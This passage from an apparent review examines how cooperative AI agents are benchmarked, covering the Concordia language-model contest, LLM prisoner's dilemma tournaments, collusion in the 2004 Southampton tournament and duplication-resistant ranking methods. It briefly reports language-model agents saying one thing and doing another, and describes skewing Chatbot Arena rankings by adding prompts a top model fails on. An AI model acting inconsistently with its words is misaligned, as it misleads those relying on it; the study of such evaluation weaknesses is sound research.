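They also tested whether a description of the scenario could predict a team's results. They labelled each scenario with its substrate and a few features, such as whether the focal agents were in the majority, and fitted a statistical model to 90% of the results. For eight teams, the model's predictions of the remaining results were typically off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 when the team's average score was used as the prediction. So a team's overall average was a fairly poor guide to its results in a particular scenario, even within the same benchmark. *Beyond the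 high score* (2025) continues this work by building profiles of the contest agents' cooperative abilities and comparing how well they predict scores.

### Concordia: the same idea with language models

The 2023 organisers planned a successor for agents that use language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is open-source software for text-based simulations. Agents read a description of their situation and write what they want to do, and a "game master" program that uses a language model determines what happens.

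The contest ran in late 2024 and attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. Every agent used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and determine the model's prompts.

Smith and colleagues designed five mixed-motive substrates, in which the players' interests overlap but aren't identical. They also listed the abilities they expected each substrate to require.

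| Substrate | Situation | Expected abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub but have different favourites, and some pubs may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, dealing with hidden information, using social networks |
| Haggling | Merchants negotiate the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
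| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

During two months of development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents on 14 held-back scenarios, which used the same five substrates with different times, places, co-players and numbers of players.

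Like Melting Pot, the Concordia contest had resident scenarios, with the focal agent's strategy in the majority, and visitor scenarios, with it in the minority. A resident scenario with a selfish background strategy tests whether the focal agents keep cooperating. In a visitor scenario with cooperative co-players, the focal agent has to recognise and follow their way of cooperating. The designers based the background strategies on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do.

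A language model turned the outcome of each game into points. Smith and colleagues rescaled these so that 0 was the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. They ranked the agents by Elo rating, a system from chess that estimates strength from pairwise wins and losses. The top five then played each other in a final, together with a simple baseline called the "rational agent". (The text speaks of the top six agents, but the published results show five entries and the baseline.)

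### Results by type of scenario

The agents' average score across the held-back scenarios was 0.426. In a few scenarios the average was more than half the theoretical maximum, and in one it was close to 90%. Only five of the 25 entries did significantly better than the baseline.

Smith and colleagues also estimated how scores varied with the abilities each scenario was expected to require. Scenarios that required persuasion, coordination, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a separate analysis, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

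They take the lower scores as a sign that the benchmark really tests cooperation. That is one explanation, but the abilities are hard to separate from the games, because there are eight abilities and only five substrates, and coordination appears only in the pub game. If the labels apply to whole substrates, as the published list suggests, a low score for coordination could reflect anything else that makes the pub game difficult. A scenario's theoretical maximum may also be unattainable when the co-players are stubborn, which would lower scores however good the agent is.

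Agents in the Concordia contest didn't seem to benefit as much from recognising their own copies as those in Melting Pot. Two teams built agents that tried to detect copies or likely allies, and these agents finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline. It may be harder for text agents to give a reliable signal, or these agents may have had other weaknesses.

### Did the order change on held-back scenarios?

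The paper by Smith and colleagues gives no ranking from the development phase, even in its appendices, so it can't show whether or how much the order changed. Finding out would require the scores from the contest's development leaderboard.

Several participants did report that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. But the final evaluation may have been harder, because the organisers included some uncooperative background populations. Teams also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which made earlier scores difficult to compare. As the first section showed, scores can also fall without the agents' ranking changing.

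The paper does allow a different comparison, because the finalists played first with the designers' held-back co-players and then with each other. The table gives their ranks, with Elo ratings in brackets.

| Agent | Held-back scenarios | Final between the top agents |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 (1588) | 6 (1433) |
| Fluffyagent | 2 (1577) | 2 (1538) |
| Super agent | 3 (1566) | 4 (1476) |
| Cgcal | 4 (1564) | 1 (1561) |
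| Loss-aversion agent | 5 (1562) | 3 (1533) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 (1477) | 5 (1459) |

Eight of the 15 pairs among these six agents changed order. MegaMind went from first to last, and Cgcal won. Under three other ranking methods, MegaMind came fourth in the final instead of last, but six pairs still changed order.

Some reshuffling was to be expected because the top five had been so close. MegaMind led the fifth-placed agent by 26 points, so on the usual Elo scale it would come out ahead in only about 54% of comparisons. The final separated the agents more clearly, with Cgcal finishing 128 points above MegaMind, enough to come out ahead in about 68% of comparisons.

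The two agents also worked differently. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to find the one best suited to countering its opponents. Cgcal looked for common ground with the other agents while also pursuing its own profit. Smith and colleagues didn't test whether looking for common ground works better with capable partners, and one final with six agents can't settle it. But the result does suggest that a narrow lead with one set of unfamiliar co-players is weak evidence of who will lead with another.

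### How a held-back test wears out

Developers who adjust their agents after seeing their scores on a held-back test have started using that test to select agents. The same applies to Chong and colleagues' test opponents.

Suppose a team makes one change a day to its agent and keeps the change if the average score on 12 held-back scenarios rises. Suppose also that no change affects the average score across all possible scenarios, but each moves the average on these 12 up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. By keeping only the improvements, the team gains an average of 0.004 a day, or 0.08 after 20 days. This gain would disappear on new scenarios.

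The practice phase of the Melting Pot contest was open to this problem, since teams received scores on 12 of the final 51 scenarios. In the example, those 12 scenarios would still raise the team's final average by about 0.02 (0.08 × 12/51), a small advantage that could decide a close contest. Each team could also enter up to three agents in the final and count only the best score, which adds some of the selection bias described in the section on Chong and colleagues.

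Concordia's organisers avoided this problem by withholding all 14 final scenarios until the development phase had ended. The public leaderboard still affected what teams built. In a survey of 20 teams, participants said they watched the top agents and adapted their strategies to emerging trends. Some hid their methods by giving their agents misleading or obscure names. So the entries weren't independent, and many were probably suited to the same public scenarios.

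Publishing a test also makes it less effective. Agapiou and colleagues describe the standard Melting Pot scenarios in detail and rely on researchers not to train on them. But a developer can benefit from the descriptions without breaking that rule. In the 2023 contest, one set of agents first cleaned the river to get a bot to join in, then left the bot to clean while they ate. This works only with a bot that responds to others' cleaning, and the public scenarios had several.

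The designers' main reply is that they can keep making new co-players. Leibo and colleagues argue that better learning algorithms will also produce better bots, so the benchmark can improve along with the agents. Anyone can contribute new scenarios. The contest organisers made 51 for the 2023 final, which shows that making them is practical.

When a benchmark's co-players change, scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. The order changed in Melting Pot 2.0, for example, and it is hard to tell what caused the difference. Keeping the old agents and running them again on the new version would help. Smith and colleagues have released their contestants' code, so a researcher could test all 25 agents with new co-players, provided the language model stays the same.

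### Who chooses the co-players, and what they have in common

Even new bots reflect their designers' ideas about which co-players matter. Clean Up has bots that free-ride, take turns or respond to others, but none that negotiates, since the agents have no language. The designers also decide how much weight each scenario gets. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of agents depends on these weights and that their simple average is only one option.

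To address the first concern, they included competitive, cooperative and mixed games so that no single kind of co-player would dominate the results. Concordia's final also used the contestants' own agents as co-players, which the designers hadn't written. This makes the final more like Axelrod's tournaments, although the designers' scenarios still determined who reached it.

However, the finalists all ran on Gemma 2, so they were less varied than their names suggest. Agents built on the same model may interpret an ambiguous message the same way, or make the same mistakes, even if their surrounding code is different. Hayler and colleagues found that different language models can attach opposite meanings to the same signal, a kind of failure that a contest with only one model can't reveal.

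Smith and colleagues had good reasons for the restriction. It stopped richer teams from winning by paying for a stronger model, kept costs down, and made it easier to attribute differences between agents to the teams' code. It also means the ranking compares ways of using one small model from 2024. The same code might rank differently with a stronger model, particularly if it mainly made up for Gemma's weaknesses. Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and participants often saw agents say one thing and do another.

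## Language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Concordia tested language models in negotiations and other social situations. Other researchers have had language models play the prisoner's dilemma, the game Axelrod used, where the payoffs are simple and the classic strategies can serve as opponents.

Axelrod's entrants were fixed programs, but a language model receives a description of the game before it plays, so researchers can change the match length or the wording and see whether the model adapts. The model's training data probably also includes discussions of TFT. Because model calls are slow and cost money, researchers tend to run few repetitions. Knight and colleagues ran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times, whereas the first study below ran each of its tournaments once.

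### Models against the classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Six of them began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model and ten classic strategies, including TFT, Grudger and win-stay, lose-shift. One of the ten, Bayesian, estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response to the most likely one.

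Before each move, a model saw the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after that round. This chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, so matches lasted about 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds on average. Each tournament had five round robins. After each one, a strategy with N copies and an average score F received

N(F/F̄)²

copies for the next, where F̄ is the average score across strategies. The program rounded this to a whole number and kept the population at 24.

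The table gives each model's points per round, with its rank among the 12 strategies in brackets. The first two rows are for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the others are for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Models | Chance of ending | OpenAI | Gemini | Final copies (OpenAI, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2.669 (7) | 2.543 (8) | 2, 2 |
| Older | 25% | 2.565 (7) | 2.560 (9) | 2, 2 |
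| Newer | 10% | 2.803 (6) | 2.793 (7) | 3, 2 |
| Newer | 25% | 2.657 (8) | 2.718 (4) | 2, 2 |
| Newer | 75% | 2.171 (7) | 2.207 (4) | 0, 16 |
| Newer, with a random player added each time | 10% | 2.745 (8) | 2.825 (7) | 2, 3 |

The ranking of the two newer models changed with match length and when random players were added. Most of the gaps are too small to mean much after a single run, but the result is clear for matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round. In those, Gemini cooperated on 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini on 96%. As the first section showed, cooperating with Grudger is worthwhile only if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before, and here it counted for a quarter.

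The two models' scores in that tournament look close only because the models faced different pools of opponents. GPT-4o mini died out after two round robins, while there were still many cooperators to play. Gemini's average seems to include the last two round robins, in which nearly every player defected and earned about 1 point a round.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a 25% chance of ending as a "sweet spot" for stability, because no strategy gained or lost a copy in the tournament with the newer models. Rounding may explain much of this stability, because a strategy with two copies has to score about 12% above average to gain a third, or 13% below to lose one.

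The choice of models also seemed to affect which classic strategy won. When a match had a 10% chance of ending each round, Grudger finished with five copies and win-stay, lose-shift with six alongside the older models. With the newer models, both stayed at two and Bayesian grew to seven. The change may have come from the newer Gemini cooperating more, or from luck.

In the seventh tournament, three language models played only each other, Bayesian and a random player, again with a 10% chance of a match ending after each round. Gemini and Bayesian finished with six copies each, Claude 3 Haiku with five and GPT-4o mini with three. GPT-4o mini had finished ahead of Gemini in the larger field, so their order may also depend on the pool of opponents.

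### Models that write strategies

A model can also write a complete strategy in advance, so matches take little compute and researchers can inspect the strategy before it plays. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. ChatGPT-4o turned all of them into code. In the main tournaments, the strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds against others that the same model had written under the same prompt.

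Willis and colleagues also entered strategies of all three types in a tournament with 11 programs written by people, including TFT. The cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones did badly, though ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies improved markedly after the model criticised and rewrote them. Willis and colleagues point out that aggressive strategies might do better against different opponents.

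The table shows the average points per round that ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned against each other under the default prompt, without noise. Each column is for one type of strategy and each row for one type of opponent.

| Opponent | Points for aggressive | Points for cooperative | Points for neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

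Which type does best depends on how common each one is. By these figures, in a population with four players of each type, an aggressive player averages 2.08 points and a cooperative one 2.47. With eight aggressive players and two of each other type, aggressive and cooperative players both average 1.94.

Willis and colleagues ran both populations through a Moran process, in which higher-scoring players are more likely to be copied, until one type took over. In the balanced populations, aggressive players took over 14% of the time, compared with 33% for a type with no advantage. When they started with a two-thirds majority, they took over 66% of the time, almost exactly the rate for a type with no advantage.

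Noise, set at a 10% chance of flipping each move, made takeovers by aggressive players more likely in most conditions but did not put those players ahead on points. For Claude's strategies under the default prompt, the head-to-head scores imply that noise cut the cooperative players' lead in a balanced population from about 0.95 points a round to 0.36. Aggressive takeovers rose from 4% to 15%.

Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reruns the experiment with newer models. The table shows how often aggressive players took over when they started with eight of the 12 places. In the "revised" columns, the model had criticised and rewritten its own strategies.

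| Model | Default | Default, noise | Revised | Revised, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 60% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 61% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 52% | 28% | 60% |

Under the default prompt, Claude's populations were the most resistant to aggression without noise, but GPT-5.4 Mini's were the most resistant with noise. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the change in ranking. A different set of 25 strategies per type might still produce another ranking.

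Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model correlates most strongly with the outcome. This is hard to accept given the table, where revising Claude's strategies raised its figure by 47 percentage points, while the largest gap between models under the default prompt without noise is 24 points.

A low figure is also hard to interpret, because the model may have written either good cooperative strategies or poor aggressive ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies under the default prompt earned barely more than 1 point a round against any of the three types. The strategies never played against another company's, so the figures can't show which model would win a shared tournament.

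Differences in coding ability also complicate the comparison, because in this rerun each company's model translated its own strategies into code. *Not a Monolith* (2026), a study of four Chinese laboratories, avoids this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate all 1,800 strategies.

### CoopEval's three measures

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), pairs models from different companies. It uses the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and collective interests conflict. Six models play in every possible combination, three times each. The benchmark also adds arrangements that can support cooperation, such as repeating the game or letting the players sign contracts.

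Tewolde and colleagues note that no independent standard exists for performance in such games, so they can measure an agent only relative to a population. They use three measures:

- The mean is a model's average score over all pairings, which gives every model in the pool equal weight.
- Fitness is a model's score after the population has adapted. The models start with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplies each share by e^(0.1u), where u is the model's current average score, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. This is a form of replicator dynamics, in which successful models make up a growing share of the population.
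- The deviation rating treats the choice of model as a game between users. It looks for a pattern of choices in which no user would gain by committing to a single model instead, and in which such a switch would be as costly as possible. Models rank higher the less a user would lose by switching to them. Adding a copy of a model doesn't change the ratings.

The first section's pool of TFT, always-cooperate and always-defect shows how much the first two measures can differ. With equal shares, always-defect has the highest mean. Under replicator dynamics, always-defect grows at first, but TFT overtakes it as always-cooperate shrinks and there are fewer players to exploit. After 1,000 steps, the population is roughly 84% TFT and 16% always-cooperate, with almost no always-defect left. In that population, always-defect has a fitness of about 2.0, while TFT and always-cooperate both have 3.

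One fault of the mean is that it rewards a strategy for exploiting opponents that nobody would keep using. Fitness corrects this, but it also gives always-cooperate the maximum score, because the final population contains no defectors to test it.

The next table shows CoopEval's results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with ranks in brackets. Mutual cooperation earned 2 points a round and mutual defection 1. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the previous three rounds. To remove luck in match length, Tewolde and colleagues always ran 15 rounds and weighted each by the chance of reaching it. The last column is an average rank, so lower is better.

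| Model | Mean | Fitness | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.815 (1) | 1.932 (2) | 1.5 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.812 (2) | 1.866 (4) | 3.5 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.772 (3) | 1.923 (3) | 4.3 (5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.771 (4) | 1.974 (1) | 3.8 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 1.747 (5) | 1.833 (5) | 3.2 (2) |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.701 (6) | 1.799 (6) | 4.7 (6) |

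The three measures give three different rankings, but much of the reordering could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 leads Claude by 0.003 on the mean, and the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score is 0.070.

The ranking reverses more clearly in the repeated public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. Qwen had a higher mean than GPT-4o (1.163 to 1.136) but lower fitness (1.237 to 1.308), with margins of error of 0.01 or less.

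In the prisoner's dilemma, the benchmark also varied the chance of another round and the number of past rounds shown. Three models each had the best mean in at least one of the five combinations, while GPT-4o was in the bottom two every time. With three repetitions per pairing, the benchmark seems able to identify a weak model but not the best one.

### A game the models have read about

TFT was new to many of the agents described in earlier sections, but a language model can recognise it from its training data. A good result against TFT may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

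Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models reasoned and did not simply recall the literature. They argue this because matches ended unpredictably, some opponents were other language models, and the two companies' models played differently although they had presumably been trained on the same research. These are good reasons to think that recall didn't dictate every move. But models can learn different things from the same research, and most of their opponents were famous strategies.

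The tournament with a 75% chance of ending is a better test, because the usual advice to cooperate and reciprocate is wrong there. Gemini rarely followed that advice. In one exception, it miscalculated the expected match length as four rounds, then explained its cooperation by citing TFT's success. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating, perhaps because it relied too much on the usual advice or had a general bias toward cooperation.

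Some researchers disguise the game. CoopEval never names it and calls the actions A0 and A1. The newer models still defected almost every time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated much more when it was repeated, so they evidently didn't need the name to play sensibly. But Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did better in this game than in the other three because it is simple or overrepresented in their training data.

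Changing the story may not hide the prisoner's dilemma from models either. Willis and colleagues presented it as a trade negotiation, among other scenarios, and the models still seemed to recognise its structure and apply strategies from game theory. A new story can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether a model remembers the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the scenario was about academic researchers sharing findings, but this problem disappeared when it was about commercial engineers.

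*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) renames the actions blue and yellow and lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 points to 4. Such a small change in payoff leaves the best response to most familiar opponents the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the wording of the instructions, the model's persona and the format of the match history. Checks like these can show whether a result depends on the prompt, but they don't test the model against unfamiliar opponents.

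Researchers could easily produce unfamiliar opponents by drawing lookup tables at random, as Chong and colleagues did, or by using artificial strategies like A and B from the first section. But *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026) still tests four models against TFT, always-cooperate, always-defect and a random player.

### Many agents, few models

All 25 entries in the Concordia contest ran on one model. This overlap is also a problem, though a milder one, in tournaments between models. Two of CoopEval's six entrants are Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, so a single model makes up a third of the pool used to calculate every mean score.

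Strategies that one model writes can also be very similar. Zúñiga Bolívar sorted each set of 25 strategies into ten bands by how often they cooperated, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of strategies in band i. The quantity e^H converts this into an equivalent number of equally common types. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the default prompt, H averaged 0.28 across the three sets, which corresponds to about 1.3 types. The most varied sets, Gemini 3.1 Pro's revised strategies, had about 5.4. Strategies with the same cooperation rate can still behave differently, so these figures probably understate the variety, but 25 strategies are clearly not 25 independent opponents.

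Similar opponents make an average score less certain. Suppose a pool has m agents on each of B base models, and an entrant's results against two agents on the same model have a correlation of ρ. If results against different models are uncorrelated, the average is only as precise as one from

Bm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent opponents. With 100 agents on five models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 9.5 opponents. With 1,000 agents on the same five models, it is still less than 10.

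This matters less if the same few models will also power most of the opponents an agent meets once deployed. The small pool then reflects the real population, so testing against it is sensible as long as people keep using those models.

### When the models are replaced

A tournament's pool of language models may not stay current for long. CoopEval, which appeared in April 2026, included Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a month later Zúñiga Bolívar was testing Claude Sonnet 4.6.

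A new version of a model may play like the old one under some conditions but not others. The table compares the newer models with those that Willis and colleagues tested, showing how often aggressive players took over under the default prompt.

| Starting population | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4% | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| Two-thirds aggressive | 36% | 12% | 66% | 22% |
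| Two-thirds aggressive, with noise | 41% | 60% | 59% | 52% |

In balanced populations, the two versions of Claude look almost identical. When aggressive players start with a majority, the newer version resists them much better without noise but worse with it. The older figures come from only 100 runs each, and the two studies translated strategies into code differently, so some of the change may not come from the models. Testing only balanced populations would have suggested that the upgrade made no difference.

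*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also finds that cooperation varies between generations of models as well as between companies.

Replacing one model can also change the scores of all the others. In CoopEval's single-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and the newer models nearly always defected. Two defectors get 1 point each, so a newer model could score much more than 1 only against GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.278 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.167. On the fitness measure, with GPT-4o eliminated from the population, both scored 1.000.

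Replicator dynamics can therefore give some idea of what happens when people abandon a weak model, but not of the effect of the model that replaces it. The method only multiplies existing shares, so the share of a model that wasn't in the original tournament always remains zero.

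## How the choice of entrants can distort a ranking, and ranking rules that resist it

CoopEval's designers chose its six entrants, two of which ran on the same Gemini model. In a tournament that anyone can enter, entrants can change the pool on purpose. A team from the University of Southampton did so in a 2004 tournament marking the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's.

### The 2004 anniversary tournament

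The organisers, Graham Kendall and the coevolution researchers Paul Darwen and Xin Yao, let each participant enter several programs. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how their team won. Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it to teammates as a leader or a helper. Once a helper recognised a leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected and earned 5 points a round. Against programs outside the team, helpers defected and the winning leader played ordinary TFT.

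Noise could garble these signals. If each move has a 10% chance of being flipped, two programs using a three-move code recognise each other only 53% of the time. The team therefore borrowed error-correcting codes from telecommunications. These codes add moves so that a program can still read a signal with a few mistakes in it. A 15-move error-correcting code raises the recognition rate to 89%.

*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the rival entrants Slany and Kienreich, reproduces the top scores from the league without noise. Southampton's programs came first, second and third with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, and Grudger came fourth with 100,611. Sources disagree about how many programs entered. Slany and Kienreich count 223, as do Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the organiser she interviewed, while Glynatsi and Knight give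 233. Grossman says 60 of the programs were Southampton's, but Rogers and colleagues describe four teams of 28, or 112 programs. Slany and Kienreich also give 112, which is just over half of 223.

The helpers affected the order of the other entrants too, much like the kingmakers in Axelrod's first tournament. Slany and Kienreich think Grudger ranked so high because about half the field always defected against outsiders. Grudger stops cooperating with such opponents after one round, while more forgiving programs lose points by trying to restore cooperation.

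A much smaller team than Southampton's can also succeed. Rogers and colleagues ran noisy tournaments with 18 standard strategies, in which TFT came sixth. A team leader that played TFT against outsiders came second with one helper and first with two. With four helpers it averaged 2.568 points a round, while an ordinary TFT program in the same field averaged 2.103.

Limiting the number of entries helps only if the organisers can tell who is behind each one. The 2005 rules allowed 20 programs per institution, and Southampton won the noisy league again. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich entered some of their programs under an invented name, apparently without the organisers noticing. They also submitted more than 10,000 helpers, but the organisers accepted only one. They estimated that each extra helper would have given its leader 1,000 points and every other program 200. On those figures, 26 more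 helpers would have put their best leader ahead of Southampton's.

A program's behaviour is also not reliable evidence of collusion. In a 2005 league limited to one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-ranked programs of helping the winner. They then found that both programs also gave in to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, without any arrangement. They conclude that the apparent teamwork was probably a coincidence, and show that no algorithm can detect collusion in every case.

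### Duplicates without collusion

An extra entrant can distort a ranking even if it wasn't designed to help another entrant. Suppose rock, paper and scissors play a round robin in which a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Each wins once and loses once, so all three total 0. Then someone enters a second copy of scissors. Rock beats both copies and loses to paper, so it totals +1. Paper beats rock and loses to both copies, so it totals −1. Each copy of scissors still totals 0.

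The duplicate scissors entry helps rock, not scissors, because rock beats scissors and scissors now has twice the weight in everyone's average. A research group that enters three versions of its agent may therefore determine which of its rivals wins.

Elo ratings, which the Concordia contest used, have the same fault. If r_i and r_j are the ratings of two players, Elo predicts that i beats j with probability

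1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings settle where each player's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. An extra copy of scissors adds a win to rock's total and a loss to paper's, which in the example puts rock 92 points above scissors and paper 92 below. Elo then predicts that rock beats paper 74% of the time, although rock always loses.

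Elo can also mispredict win rates when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo estimates A's chance of beating C at only about 63%.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy is to stop giving every entrant equal weight. Their method, Nash averaging, finds a mixture of entrants that no entrant beats on average. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two people each choose an entrant. The method then scores each entrant by its average result against the mixture.

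In rock-paper-scissors, let the mixture give weights a to rock, b to paper and c to scissors. Rock scores c − b against it, paper scores a − c, and scissors scores b − a. None of these can be above 0, so c ≤ b, a ≤ c and b ≤ a, which means all three weights are one third. If scissors is entered twice, the two copies have a combined weight of one third. Any split between them meets the conditions, and the method chooses the even one, a sixth each.

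| Entrant | Total, one scissors | Total, two scissors | Elo relative to scissors, two scissors | Nash average, two scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +1 | +92 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | −1 | −92 | 0 |
| Scissors (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Balduzzi and colleagues use the log-odds of winning instead of +1 and −1, but the reasoning is the same. They prove that adding exact copies never changes the scores.

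However, a slight change in the results can change the scores abruptly. In a variant of their example, the first agent beats the second by 1.5, the second beats the third by 1.5, and the first and third are almost even. If the third narrowly beats the first, the three form a cycle and all score 0. If the first narrowly beats the third, it gets all the weight, and the second agent's score falls to −1.5. The leaders of IPD tournaments are often only hundredths of a point apart, so which of these happens could depend on luck.

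Nash averaging also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true of points in the IPD. One way round this is to treat the opponents as tasks and use the equilibrium to select the hardest ones, as Balduzzi and colleagues did with Atari video games. In the first section's pool of TFT, always-cooperate, always-defect and Grudger, this puts all the weight on always-defect as an opponent, so strategies are ranked only by their worst-case score. Always-defect then ranks first with 10 points, ahead of TFT and Grudger with 9, although it came last in the round robin.

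### Ranking by votes

Lanctot and colleagues borrow from the theory of elections. They treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. Only the order within each task counts, so nobody has to decide how many points in one game equal a point in another. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a huge one.

Under some voting rules, adding a copy of a candidate never changes how the others rank. Of the nine rules that Lanctot and colleagues compare, three have this property: ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries. The researchers favour maximal lotteries. This rule finds an equilibrium mixture, much like Nash averaging, but it uses the margins by which voters prefer one agent to another.

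The guarantee covers copies of candidates but not copies of voters. That makes sense in an election, where two people with the same opinion should count twice. But in a round robin every entrant is also an opponent, so the effect of a copy depends on how votes are defined. If each match counts as a vote between its two players, adding a second scissors leaves the cycle between rock, paper and scissors intact. If each opponent votes by ranking everyone's results against it, the second scissors adds a voter who ranks rock first. Rock then beats scissors by three votes to one and ties with paper at two each, whereas it lost to paper before.

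Lanctot and colleagues also tested prediction, using 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. They used most of the games to rank the players under each rule, then checked how well each ranking predicted the order of players in 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, had the lowest error, and two versions of approval voting also did significantly better than Elo. None of these rules guarantees resistance to copies. The test games came from the same community of players, so they provide little evidence of how well the rules would predict results for players who had never taken part.

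### Ratings for language models

Duplication can also distort public leaderboards for language models. On Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. Anyone can submit many similar prompts that suit a particular model.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat this kind of evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer it. The prompt player earns points when the prompt separates the two models, while the king and the rebel each try to choose the model that gives the better answer. The rebel loses a point for choosing the same model as the king. A model's rating is how well the king would do by choosing it against the equilibrium mixture of prompts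 and rebel models.

Such a game can have several equilibria that give different ratings. A common way to choose one is to start with equal weights on every option and move gradually towards an equilibrium. But if A is entered once and B nine times, B starts with 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead set the starting weights using how similar the options' payoffs are, so that the nine copies of B together start with 50%.

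Liu and colleagues tested the equilibrium ranking with 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking with 250 added prompts, but stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Gemini also judged the answers, which is a reason to doubt that it was the best model, but not that the equilibrium ranking was more stable. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though they report that near-copies affected the ranking gradually.

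Deviation ratings, one of CoopEval's three measures, avoid having to choose an equilibrium. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, imagine a coordinator who draws a combination of strategies for the players. For two players, let σ(i, j) be the probability of drawing i for the first and j for the second. Strategy k's rating is what the first player would gain by always using k instead of following the draw:

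r(k) = Σ σ(i, j) [u(k, j) − u(i, j)].

The method chooses σ to make the highest rating as low as possible, then the next highest, and so on. Several choices of σ may achieve this, but they all give the same ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that adding exact copies of a strategy doesn't change the ratings, and that a strategy that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. Unlike Nash averaging, the method works for any number of players and doesn't require one player's gain to be another's loss, so it can handle IPD points.

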